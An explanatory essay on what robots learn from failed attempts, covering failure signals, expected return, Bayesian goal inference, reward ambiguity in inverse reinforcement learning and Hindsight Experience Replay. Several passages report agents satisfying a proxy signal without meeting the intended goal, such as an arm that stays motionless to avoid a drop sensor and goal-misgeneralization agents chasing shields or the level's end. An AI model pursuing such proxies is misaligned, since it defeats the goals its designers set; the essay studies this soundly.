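# What an Embodied Agent Learns About Intent From Its Own Failed Attempts

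## What would it mean for a robot to learn the goal and not just how to avoid failing?

In robot learning, a machine gets its behavior from data instead of from rules that an engineer writes by hand. Much of that data consists of recorded attempts at a task, many of which fail. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, recorded 124,354 attempts by one robot model at 85 manipulation tasks, and 85,969 of them, roughly seven in ten, were failures. Researchers often discard failed attempts or give them only a coarse label, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the data that robots train on.

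Some training methods use a robot's failed attempts, but it is not obvious what the robot learns from them. It may learn to bring about the outcome its designers wanted, or only to avoid whatever marks an attempt as failed, and the two can look the same during training.

### A mug, a coaster and a sensor

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a mug on a coaster, and the only feedback in training is a sensor that reports a failure whenever the mug hits the floor. The *intended goal* is the outcome that the people who set the task want, in this case a mug on a coaster, whether or not the training signal captures it. The *failure signal* is anything in training that marks an attempt as failed, such as a label, a penalty or an early end to the attempt. In this example, it is the sensor's report.

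Now suppose the arm makes a hundred attempts, of which seventy end with the mug on the coaster and thirty with the mug on the floor. "Put the mug on the coaster" ranks the seventy above the thirty. So does "do not trigger the sensor". Nobody could tell from these hundred recordings which of the two rules had produced the ranking. They disagree only about endings that the record happens not to contain:

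| How the attempt ends | Intended goal met? | Sensor triggered? |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | Yes | No |
| Mug on the floor | No | Yes |
| Mug left where it was | No | No |
| Mug on the table beside the coaster | No | No |

A robot arm can avoid triggering the failure sensor by never moving, but then it doesn't do its task. This is an example of *failure avoidance*, which is behavior that makes the failure signal less likely without achieving the intended goal.

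The mug example is simple, but its drop sensor is realistic. *UniCross* (2026), which trains robot hands to manipulate objects, penalizes attempts that end early because the hand dropped the object. It counts a drop when every part of the hand is more than a set distance from the object. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) also penalizes drops. Both add separate rewards for moving the object toward its target, which the mug example omits to show what the drop signal contributes by itself.

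It contributes rather little. Zhao and colleagues sorted failures into 36 types, and losing an established grasp is only one. Others include handling the wrong object, aiming for the wrong destination, setting an object down outside the allowed area, and hovering or stalling when the robot could clearly act. In the mug's case, a floor sensor could miss all four. A detector of local errors has the opposite weakness, because it can flag attempts that go on to succeed. Of the 8,988 successful attempts that Zhao and colleagues annotated in detail, 379 contained a failure along the way, such as a grip that slipped before a second try worked.

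### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most methods that learn from failure belong to reinforcement learning or borrow from it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where the arm, the mug and the coaster are. The robot usually has only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image, which may be incomplete. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the robot's actions from what it observes. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt by a policy from start to end, also called a trajectory or an episode.

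At each step the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less. Since neither the world nor the policy is fully predictable, training aims at the average. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the quantity to maximize as the expected return, which in common notation is

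$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ is a rollout of T steps under that policy, and r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. 𝔼 is the average over all rollouts the policy might produce.

In the mug example, let the reward be −1 when the sensor reports a failure and 0 otherwise, and set γ to 1. A policy that drops the mug in one attempt out of ten and otherwise reaches the coaster has an expected return of −0.1. A policy that never moves has an expected return of 0, the maximum possible. If the designers add a reward of +1 for a mug on the coaster, the first policy's expected return rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the motionless policy's stays at 0.

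A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a given situation, assuming the policy carries on from there. The estimate can be low before the robot has lost any reward, for example when a mug is slipping out of the gripper and will probably fall.

According to the textbook, a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This convention is sensible within the theory, and the algorithms depend on it. But it can't settle whether a robot learned what people meant, because under the sensor's reward, the "goal" in this sense is to keep the sensor from triggering. The reward and the intended goal therefore need separate names.

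A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input along with the observation, so the same network can put the mug on the coaster or on the shelf, depending on the request. The reward also depends on both the goal and the state. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, illustrate the appeal with a walk to the supermarket. If the route passes the dentist, the same walk is also a successful example of going to the dentist. It is a useful but unsuccessful example for the gym if it crosses a road that leads there, and a negative example for the office. Hindsight relabeling builds on this to learn from failed attempts, storing each one as if its goal had been an outcome that it did reach. Matthews and colleagues state that they assume the reward for every goal is already available, which means someone must have specified what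 counts as reaching the dentist.

### Three things that a failure can improve

"Learning from failure" covers at least three different improvements, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

A robot can learn *how the world responds* to its actions. A dropped mug shows what happens when the grip is too loose, whatever anyone wanted done with the mug. Models that have seen mostly successes can be badly wrong about what an action will do. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. The tests included thirty action sequences that fail on a real arm picking up and placing a cup. A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted something closer to success for 27 of them, as measured by an automatic comparison of images. After training that included failures,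 the number fell to 10.

Better predictions did not reliably improve the robot's performance. In a simulated kitchen, Xu and colleagues trained a model on failed grasps until it separated good actions from bad ones more sharply, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training raised that to 26, but the model had by then lost much of the sharper separation.

A second possible gain is skill at a goal the robot has already been given. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robot runs its current policy, and the method sorts the rollouts into successes and failures. It then uses a model of the robot's dynamics and a value function to replace the actions that led to failure with better ones, and trains the policy on the successes and the repaired failures. This may well produce a more capable robot, but sorting the rollouts requires a definition of success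 from the start.

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that failed attempts show what to avoid but do not supply actions worth copying. Its method therefore uses collisions to lower the value function and excludes them from the examples that the policy imitates. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts at a pushing task to the training data. Behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions, dropped from 15.1% success to 13.6%. A policy trained inside a world model improved from 17.3% to 18.5% on average, since the failures still held accurate information about how objects move when pushed. That gain is smaller than the paper's reported spread, so it is only suggestive.

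Imitation learning does not necessarily benefit from failed attempts, even when they are labeled as failures. *LEAF* (2026) describes fine-tuning two robot models on both successes and failures, with the outcome written into each instruction, and then requesting success at test time. The models showed only limited learning from the failures.

The remaining gain is knowing which goal was meant, and the classic cases involve watching someone else. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* recounts experiments in which 18-month-old infants saw an adult try and fail to complete an act, then carried out the intended act, which they had never seen. The counterpart in robotics is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) summarizes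 a method by Grollman and Billard (2011) that learns from human demonstrations that all miss the target. Someone must first label the demonstrations as failures and sort them by hand into overshoots and undershoots. Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) combined successful and failed demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that their method favors behavior whose measurable features resemble those of the successes and differ from those of the failures.

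These gains are separate kinds of progress. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world can make the system more competent at reaching the wrong outcome. For example, a robot arm that knows how mugs fall, but whose reward model only penalizes dropping them, may plan never to pick one up.

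### A definition in terms of behavior

A usable definition follows from the mug: **a policy has learned the intended goal to the extent that it still brings about the outcome when the goal and the failure signal come apart.**

To tell whether a policy has learned the goal or only how to avoid failing, a test has to change something the policy observes. Suppose the coaster lay in the same spot in every training attempt, and someone now moves it twenty centimeters to the left. A policy that has learned to set mugs down at the old spot, where they never fall, will put this one on the bare table, and the floor sensor will detect no failure even though the mug isn't on the coaster. Switching off the sensor after training is no test if the policy never received its reading as an input, since the policy would act the same either way.

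All of this describes what the robot does and requires no claim about its thoughts. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) take the same approach in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They call behavior consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing that task well there, and they state that this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behavior, as with the hundred mug recordings.

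One experiment by Shah and colleagues produced behavior close to failure avoidance. In a simple grid game, an agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. The agent trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and then played for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though the reward had been correct throughout. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

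The definition should not penalize a policy for the robot's physical limits. An arm with a weak gripper may fail to reach the coaster however well it was trained. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by measuring performance against what the system is capable of, on a scale from 0 (no use of its abilities) to 1 (full use). If the arm could reach the coaster at most 60% of the time, and would never reach it without using its abilities, a policy that succeeds 54% of the time would score 0.9. In practice, the hard part is estimating the maximum success rate.

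*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because no observation can distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it. For example, nearly all the evidence that fits the goal "mug on the coaster" also fits "mug on the coaster, unless it is a Tuesday in March".

The problem also arises in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent could have learned to move right or to go to the wall, and the researchers needed further experiments to favor the first explanation.

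The objection seems right, and it limits what the definition can show. No test can uniquely identify a policy's goal, but a test can show that the policy's behavior fits the intended goal better than a particular alternative, in situations where the two goals call for different behavior. That is enough to be useful here because the alternative, avoiding failure, is already known.

### Whose failures?

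Experiments on learning from failure do not always use the learner's own failures. The 8,000 failed pushes came from adding noise to the actions. Xu and colleagues made most of their failures by altering successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and then running the altered actions to see what happened. Failures made in these ways are convenient, but they are not interchangeable with the learner's own.

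In simulation, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 fresh failures by the robot's own policy and another on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful examples and the same amount of training. They then measured how much higher each model valued successful actions than failing ones. The gap was 0.014 with the policy's own failures and 0.124 with the manufactured ones. This may be partly because a manufactured failure shares its opening moves with a success, which isolates the change that caused the failure. But the test cases were also altered demonstrations, which probably favored the second model, and the two sets of training failures differed in type and timing. Xu and colleagues do not conclude that a policy's own failures are useless in general.

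For improving skill, a robot's own failures show where its particular policy goes wrong, which substitutes for those failures cannot do. Zhao and colleagues had human operators take over after a real arm had missed a grasp, dropped an object or misplaced it, and finish the task from there. Training on these corrections raised average success on two block-handling tasks by 7 percentage points more than training on a matched amount of ordinary demonstrations.

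The difference is larger still for knowledge of the goal. The infants could work out what the adult meant to do because the adult's aim shaped the failed movement. A robot early in training may swing the mug across the table more or less at random and drop it. Nothing in that motion points to the coaster, so any information about the intended goal has to come from the label that a person or a sensor attaches to the rollout.

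## How much does a failure reveal about the goal?

Bayes' rule can put a number on what that label contributes. It starts from a *prior*, which is the probability of each candidate goal before the new evidence, and multiplies it by a *likelihood*, which is the probability of the evidence if that candidate were the true goal. Suppose a robot watches a person try to put a mug somewhere and miss. For each candidate goal g,

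$$P(g \mid \text{attempt}) \propto P(g)\,P(\text{attempt} \mid g)$$

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. A person who wants the mug on the coaster moves it toward the coaster. A movement that stops just short of the coaster is therefore much more probable if the coaster was the goal than if the shelf was, even though the attempt failed.

When the robot makes the attempt itself, this source of information disappears. Its policy chooses movements from what it observes and what it learned earlier, perhaps with some randomness. Given all that, the movement was equally probable whichever goal people had in mind, so P(attempt | g) is the same for every g and cancels in the rescaling. What remains is the label:

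$$P(g \mid \text{attempt}, \text{label}) \propto P(g)\,P(\text{label} \mid \text{attempt}, g)$$

A robot trained on human demonstrations may well head straight for the coaster. An onlooker who never saw the demonstrations could learn something about the goal from that, but the robot can't, because its prior already includes the demonstrations.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, ran an experiment that separates a movement from the aim behind it. In an earlier experiment, 18-month-olds had completed an adult's failed acts, and this one tested how children respond when an inanimate object traces the same movements. Macmillan's textbook illustration *Imitating intentions* gives the example of a dumbbell. Toddlers who saw a person fail to pull its ends off pulled them off themselves, whereas those who saw a mechanical device did not imitate it at all. *The Understanding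 of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* mentions a dispute over whether this task measures a grasp of intentions or of desires. Either would link the person's movement to an outcome, which is all the first formula needs, but a robot early in training is closer to the mechanical device.

### A hundred places for the mug

In a simple example, a table is divided into a ten-by-ten grid, and each of the 100 cells is equally likely to be the target. The robot can put the mug in any cell, and a truthful label then reports success or failure. Information is usually measured in *bits*, and one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates.

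A failure rules out one cell and leaves 99, so the robot gains log₂(100/99) ≈ 0.014 bits. A success leaves one cell and is worth log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred first tries. The expected gain from one try is

$$0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

and more than four-fifths of that comes from the small chance of success.

The information from failures accumulates, reaching one bit after the robot has failed at 50 different cells. Counting from the start, the robot needs 50.5 tries on average to hit the target. A failure reveals more when fewer candidates remain, and with only two cells left, it identifies the target. The low figure therefore comes from the robot's broad initial uncertainty as much as from failure itself, and a robot that starts with a good guess about what people want can learn a lot from being wrong.

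The floor sensor is a worse case because a mug on the floor triggers it whichever of the 100 cells is the target. P(label | attempt, g) therefore doesn't vary with g, and the information gain is exactly 0 bits. After a thousand dropped mugs, all 100 candidates would still be as likely as they were at the start, although the robot might have learned to hold mugs very well.

A person's near miss reveals much more about the goal than the robot's own failure does. Suppose a person with an unsteady hand aims at the target, and the mug is equally likely to end up in any cell of the three-by-three block around it. If the mug lands away from the edge of the table, nine candidates remain. A failure label removes the cell where it landed and leaves eight. The near miss therefore provides log₂(100/8) ≈ 3.64 bits, about 250 times what the robot gets from its own failure at the same cell. The exact ratio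 depends on how unsteady the hand is, and if the person placed the mug at random, their failure would be no more informative than the robot's.

### Wrong goal or bad execution?

The grid calculation assumed that the robot knows where the mug ended up. Suppose instead that it knows only which cell it aimed at, and that it fails 40% of the time even when it aims at the target. Any failure could then be due to clumsiness rather than aiming at the wrong cell, so the information gained from one failed try falls from 0.014 bits to about 0.003.

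In *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*, Gweon and Schulz (2011) studied how infants deal with a similar doubt. An experimenter pressed a button on a green toy, and the toy played music. The experimenter then handed the infant either the green toy or a yellow one, and neither worked for the infant. Gweon and Schulz (2010) explain why the green toy failed in *Is it me or the world?*, which describes an earlier version of the experiment. The real switch was on the underside of the toy, and the infant's tray was too soft to press it.

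Of the infants with the green toy, which had just worked for someone else, 64.3% first handed it to a parent, and 35.7% first tried to get a different toy. With the yellow toy, 21.4% went to a parent first and 78.6% tried to get a different toy. The infants could have been responding to the toy's color rather than the likely cause of the failure, so Gweon and Schulz ran a second experiment in which every infant received the toy that the adults had used. When one adult had always succeeded and another had always failed, 68.4% of the infants turned to a parent first. When the toy had worked only half the time for the same adult, about 30% did.

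The infants used their own failures to learn what had caused them. They already knew the goal, which was music, and could compare their results with other people's. A robot that doesn't know the goal and has only its own failed attempts must also consider that it may have pursued the wrong goal, and it has less evidence for ruling out the other explanations.

### Scores, reasons and corrections

A yes-or-no label can yield up to one bit on average, if half of the candidates predict each answer. Seven such answers would be enough for 100 cells. Trying out single cells is an inefficient way to ask, and richer feedback helps because it divides the candidates more evenly:

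| Feedback after the robot puts the mug in the wrong cell | Candidates left | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | 99 | 0.014 bits |
| "Failed, the target is farther right" (mug in the fifth column) | 50 | 1 bit |
| "Failed, right row but wrong column" | 9 | 3.47 bits |
| A score that counts the rows and columns to the target (mug in a corner) | 1 to 10 | About 4 bits on average |
| A person moves the mug to the target | 1 | 6.64 bits |

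With the distance score, the robot needs only one more try, in a neighboring corner, to identify the target. All five rows depend on accurate feedback, but the distance score also requires the designers to have already written the target into a formula, so the robot is only recovering a goal they specified.

A correction belongs under the first formula because it is another person's attempt, and usually a successful one. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 3,585 corrections from a study of 120 people supervising a robot arm. The arm inserted shapes into colored holes, sometimes aiming for the wrong one, and people could grab it at any time. The model infers the goal from when a person intervenes by treating the arm's planned path as independent of the goal, as in the derivation above. This is a simplification, because some planned paths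 ended only slightly off the right hole.

People usually released the gripper very close to the goal, so the release point indicated the goal almost completely, and the timing of the intervention added nothing. Timing did help earlier, when the model had only the point where the person grabbed the gripper and the initial direction of the push, but not once Wang and colleagues included the latest corrections. The task was simple, with a single position to find. A correction that only tightens a slipping grip reveals nothing about where the mug should go.

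A robot can also work out which question to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that people are consistent in the aspects of a task they care about, while aspects that the demonstrations leave unspecified vary widely. Their robot looks for the aspects that vary, explains in ordinary language what it is uncertain about, and requests a demonstration that addresses it. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

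### Learning a task from other people's failures

Fifteen years earlier, Grollman and Billard had used variation in a similar way, but with demonstrations that all failed. In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), they assume that the person is attempting the task and trying to correct for failures. Any part of the movement that all the failed demonstrations share is probably right, but where they differ, all of them are probably wrong, and their spread suggests how widely to search.

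*Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) turns this into a rule for choosing velocities. An ordinary imitator would fit a bell curve to the demonstrated velocities and choose the middle. The paper's robot instead uses a curve with a dip in the middle, made by doubling a wide bell curve and subtracting a narrow one. The robot favors velocities near the demonstrated ones without repeating them, and it chooses velocities farther from them where the person varied more.

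Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, tested learning from failure on two tasks. In one, a robot flipped a foam block so that it stood on end, and in the other, it launched a ball into a basket with a catapult. Each run began with two failed demonstrations and no numerical reward. The robot succeeded after an average of 4.2 trials with the block and 6.7 with the ball. Adding a reward did not speed up learning (4.3 and 7.7 trials). A standard method that learns from rewards took 4.6 and 11.0 trials, with a much larger spread. These comparisons are based on only ten sets of demonstrations for the block and three for the ball.

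These results show that failed demonstrations can guide a search, but not that the robot knew what it was searching for. A human observer watched the trials and stopped the robot when it succeeded, so only the observer knew that the block should stand on end.

The approach also struggled when there was more to search. In simulated golf and an abstract task with a single correct point, the robot had to choose up to four numbers, such as the position of the ball and the speed of the shot. Overall, the best strategy was to search around the person's last failed attempt, and the more elaborate models of what to avoid generally did worse. Grollman and Billard explain that a cluster of human failures may mean that success is close by, or that the person has exhausted the area and the robot should look elsewhere. They suggest that an observer grade each robot trial as "better", "worse" or "no change",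 which could provide up to 1.58 bits per trial.

*Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (Shiarlis et al., 2016) adds constraints for failed demonstrations to a standard method that learns only from successes. In simulation and on data from a real robot, the new version converged faster and generalized better than the original, especially when successful demonstrations were scarce. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) also uses failed demonstrations to narrow the space of possible rewards.

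Shiarlis and colleagues motivate their work partly by pointing out that failing on purpose can be easier than succeeding. Someone who tries to hit the target and misses will tend to land near it, while someone who fails deliberately may stay well away. A misplaced mug is therefore evidence for nearby cells if the person missed by accident, but evidence against them if the person failed on purpose. A robot needs to know which kind of failure it is watching, and it may not be able to tell from the movement alone.

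A recent system infers a person's goal from a single video of a failed attempt. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) used six clips of people failing at tasks such as a box jump, a handstand and a football kick. A vision-language model inferred what each person was trying to do and wrote candidate rewards. A simulated humanoid then learned to copy the useful opening of the movement and finish the task under the inferred reward. It succeeded in 41.7% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. Policies trained on the same rewards without the opening movement never succeeded at any of the six tasks.

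That comparison shows the value of the opening movement. It is weaker evidence about goal inference, since both sets of policies used the inferred goal. A model trained on human text and images also already has a strong prior about why people run toward boxes. The backflip, which had the lowest success rate, shows how an inferred goal can be incomplete. The reward gave turning upside down a weight of only 0.05, and when the humanoid had to take over early, it jumped backward and landed safely without flipping.

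### Many rewards fit the same evidence

On the grid, enough evidence always leaves one possible cell. Rewards are harder to identify, because a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behavior optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this problem degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behavior equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior.

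Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, judge it by what the reward is for. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use, there is no need to know which one is correct. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless in this sense, because the best policy stays the best. (The scale does start to matter if the designers later add a separate reward, for saving energy, say.) *Potential shaping* is harmless too. It replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

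$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ assigns a number to each state, and zero to states that end the attempt. When the robot adds up its discounted rewards, each Φ cancels against the one from the next step. Only the value for the starting state survives, and no policy can change where the attempt started.

Other ambiguities are harmless until conditions change. Suppose letting go of the mug at a certain height puts it on the coaster 90% of the time and on the floor 10% of the time. The true reward is +1 for the coaster and −1 for the floor, so letting go is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. A badly wrong reward, with 0 for the coaster and +8 for the floor, also averages 0.8. Both rewards lead to the same behavior, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching an expert in this setting, however long they watched. But if the coaster becomes slippery and the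 mug lands on the floor half the time, letting go is worth 0 under the true reward and 4 under the wrong one.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a method learns the reward from behavior alone, the reward's value for an action is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as the mug's reward does. In practice, a learning algorithm might still avoid the strange reward because it favors simple ones, not because the data rule it out.

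Scoring whole attempts removes this ambiguity, because the mug on the floor gets its own score. But even exact scores for every possible attempt do not determine the reward in situations that cannot occur in training. If the coaster is fixed to one spot, the scores cannot show whether the reward depends on the coaster or its location. Reducing the scores to success or failure leaves at least as much undetermined. A learned reward can therefore fit all the labels and still train a policy to do the wrong thing.

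Changing the environment during training is one remedy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that expert demonstrations can resolve the ambiguity if they cover as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, the rules by which the world responds to actions. A lab can vary the dynamics easily by changing an object's weight or friction. The paper's algorithm requests the next demonstration wherever it is predicted to be most informative about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

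The guarantees assume a near-optimal expert and a reward built from features the designers listed in advance, so if "on the coaster" isn't on the list, no choice of environment will recover it. They also assume that the expert pursues the same goal in every environment and adapts to each one. A robot practicing alone could work through the same series of environments without its movements revealing anything new about what people want. That information would have to come from labels, given by someone who moves the coaster and then judges whether the mug is on it.

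## What does a robot learn when a failure is relabeled as a success at something else?

When a robot tries to put a mug on a coaster and misses, the attempt reveals little about where people wanted the mug, but it is a complete demonstration of how to put a mug where it ended up. Hindsight relabeling uses it as one.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of the method and explains it with an example from hockey. A player shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss except that these movements do not score, even though they would have scored if the net had been farther to the right.

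### From the puck to the algorithm

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) trains a goal-conditioned policy, and it needs two functions from the designers. The goal test f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 if it doesn't. The mapping m takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies, so that

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

In the paper's robot tasks, a goal is a target position for an object. The test f_g(s) equals 1 when the object is close enough to the target, and m(s) is simply the object's current position. The reward for a step is 0 if the goal is met afterwards and −1 otherwise. Training repeats these steps:

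1. Pick a starting state and a goal g, and let the policy attempt g with some random noise added to its actions.
2. Store every step in a memory called the replay buffer. Each entry holds the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the goal g.
3. Choose one or more substitute goals g′ that the attempt reached, such as m(s_T), the goal satisfied by the final state.
4. Store the steps again with g′ in place of g, and use f_g′ to recompute the rewards.
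5. Train on random samples from the buffer.

Suppose the arm should push a mug to the 60 cm mark. It pushes the mug from 10 cm to 30 cm, then to 50 cm, and stops. The buffer could then hold these rewards:

| Step | Goal 60 cm (requested) | Goal 50 cm (final position) | Goal 30 cm (passed on the way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm → 30 cm | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 30 cm → 50 cm | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The attempt contains a success at each of the other two goals, even though it looks no better under the requested goal than an attempt that pushed the mug the wrong way.

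The fourth step creates a mismatch, because the policy chose its actions while aiming for 60 cm and might have acted differently if the goal had been 50 cm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns from actions that the current policy chose for the goal in question, so it can't use the relabeled steps as they are. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from actions chosen for any reason. It trains a network Q, which estimates the value of an action in a given state for a given goal, toward the target

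$$y = r' + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1},\, \pi(s_{t+1}, g'),\, g'\big)$$

The recomputed reward r′ covers the step that took place, and the second term covers what the current policy would do next if its goal were g′. The formula depends on the action's result but not on why the robot took it. The goal influences the robot's choices but not the physics of the mug, so the recorded result is valid for any goal.

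Relabeling can still make luck look like skill, because it picks the goal after the outcome is known. Suppose a robot drops a mug 16 times, aiming for each of four cells four times, and the mug bounces into one of the cells at random each time. For any one cell, the four original entries include one success on average. Relabeling adds about four more entries, all successes, from the drops that landed there. The buffer now has about five successes in eight entries for an action that works a quarter of the time. The original entries reduce this distortion, and it disappears if actions have predictable results.

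### The experiments of 2017

The simplest test used a row of bits. Each action flipped one bit, and the reward was −1 until the row matched a random target. Without relabeling, a standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible states. With relabeling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ states. No training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of those states, so the network must have generalized from the targets it had reached to targets it had not.

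Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. The only rewards were the binary ones described above. On its own, the standard algorithm solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for exploring new states led to only some progress on sliding. With relabeling, it solved all three almost perfectly, though the picking task was made easier by starting half of its training attempts with the box already in the gripper.

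Relabeling also helped when every attempt had the same goal, although the arm learned faster when the goals varied. The best substitute goals were states that the robot reached later in the same attempt. Performance was best with 4 or 8 substitutes for each original entry, which leaves a fifth or a ninth of the buffer with the requested goal. Performance dropped with more than 8, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to the small remaining share of original entries.

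The picking policy, trained in simulation, succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on a physical robot. It had trained on exact positions and could not handle small errors in locating the box. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but the failures came from perception, not from a misunderstood goal.

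These results are old, but the method is still in use. *ACDC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds on HER and improves the choice of which attempts a robot arm should replay. Like HER, it relies on a given mapping from states to goals and a distance within which a goal counts as reached.

### Where the intended goal enters

Relabeled entries teach the robot how to reach outcomes, but they contain no information about what people want. Suppose one designer wants the mug on the coaster and another wants it on the shelf, and the robot happens to make the same movements for both. Relabeling replaces the original goal with the place where the mug ended up and recomputes the reward from that position, so the relabeled entries are identical for both designers.

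People have to choose the requested goal. The policy receives it as an input, and in the original entries f_g compares the result with that goal. This may be partly why crowding those entries out of the buffer hurts performance.

The designers also decide which features of an outcome count. In the Farama Foundation's documentation for a version of the pushing task, the "achieved goal" consists only of the block's three position coordinates. In the 2017 experiments, the arm learned to move the box by both pushing and rolling it, which was fine because the goal did not specify which side should face up. If the object were a full mug, the same definition would count a spilled mug at the target position as a success. Relabeling would multiply the mistake by turning every spill into a correct example of reaching some position. The designers could solve this by adding the mug's tilt to the goal,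 but they would have to anticipate the problem.

HER does avoid the problem with the floor sensor, which an arm can satisfy by never moving. A motionless arm receives −1 at every step unless the mug is already at its target. Relabeling its attempt adds only the trivial lesson that an untouched mug stays in place. As long as f_g captures the intended goal, the reward does not favor avoiding failure over achieving that goal.

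### Does reaching any goal amount to knowing the right one?

OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* makes the more ambitious claim that, if the substitution is repeated often enough, the algorithm eventually learns to achieve arbitrary goals, "including the goals that we really want to achieve". One could argue further that a policy that brings about whatever outcome people request, even one it never saw in training, has learned to do what they intend.

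If someone moves the coaster and gives the robot the new coordinates, a well-trained HER policy will put the mug in the new place. By a behavioral standard, the policy does pursue the goal it receives.

But the coordinates had to change too. If the coaster moves and the coordinates stay the same, the policy will put the mug on the bare table, and f_g will count this as a success. A person or another system has to translate "on the coaster" into coordinates. The policy also doesn't rank the goals it can reach. If the training goals include the edge of the table, it will learn to leave a mug there as readily as on the coaster. Generalizing across goals therefore extends the robot's skill to new requests, but the robot doesn't learn from it which request to expect or what the request leaves unsaid.

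Relabeling may even pull training away from the goals the robot is asked to reach. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hindsight Planner* that the requested goals differ in distribution from those a clumsy robot reaches. Training on relabeled attempts optimizes for the reached goals, so the resulting policy can do worse on the requested ones, particularly when data are scarce. This isn't inevitable, because a network with enough capacity and broad enough data could do well on both, and HER keeps the requested goals in its buffer.

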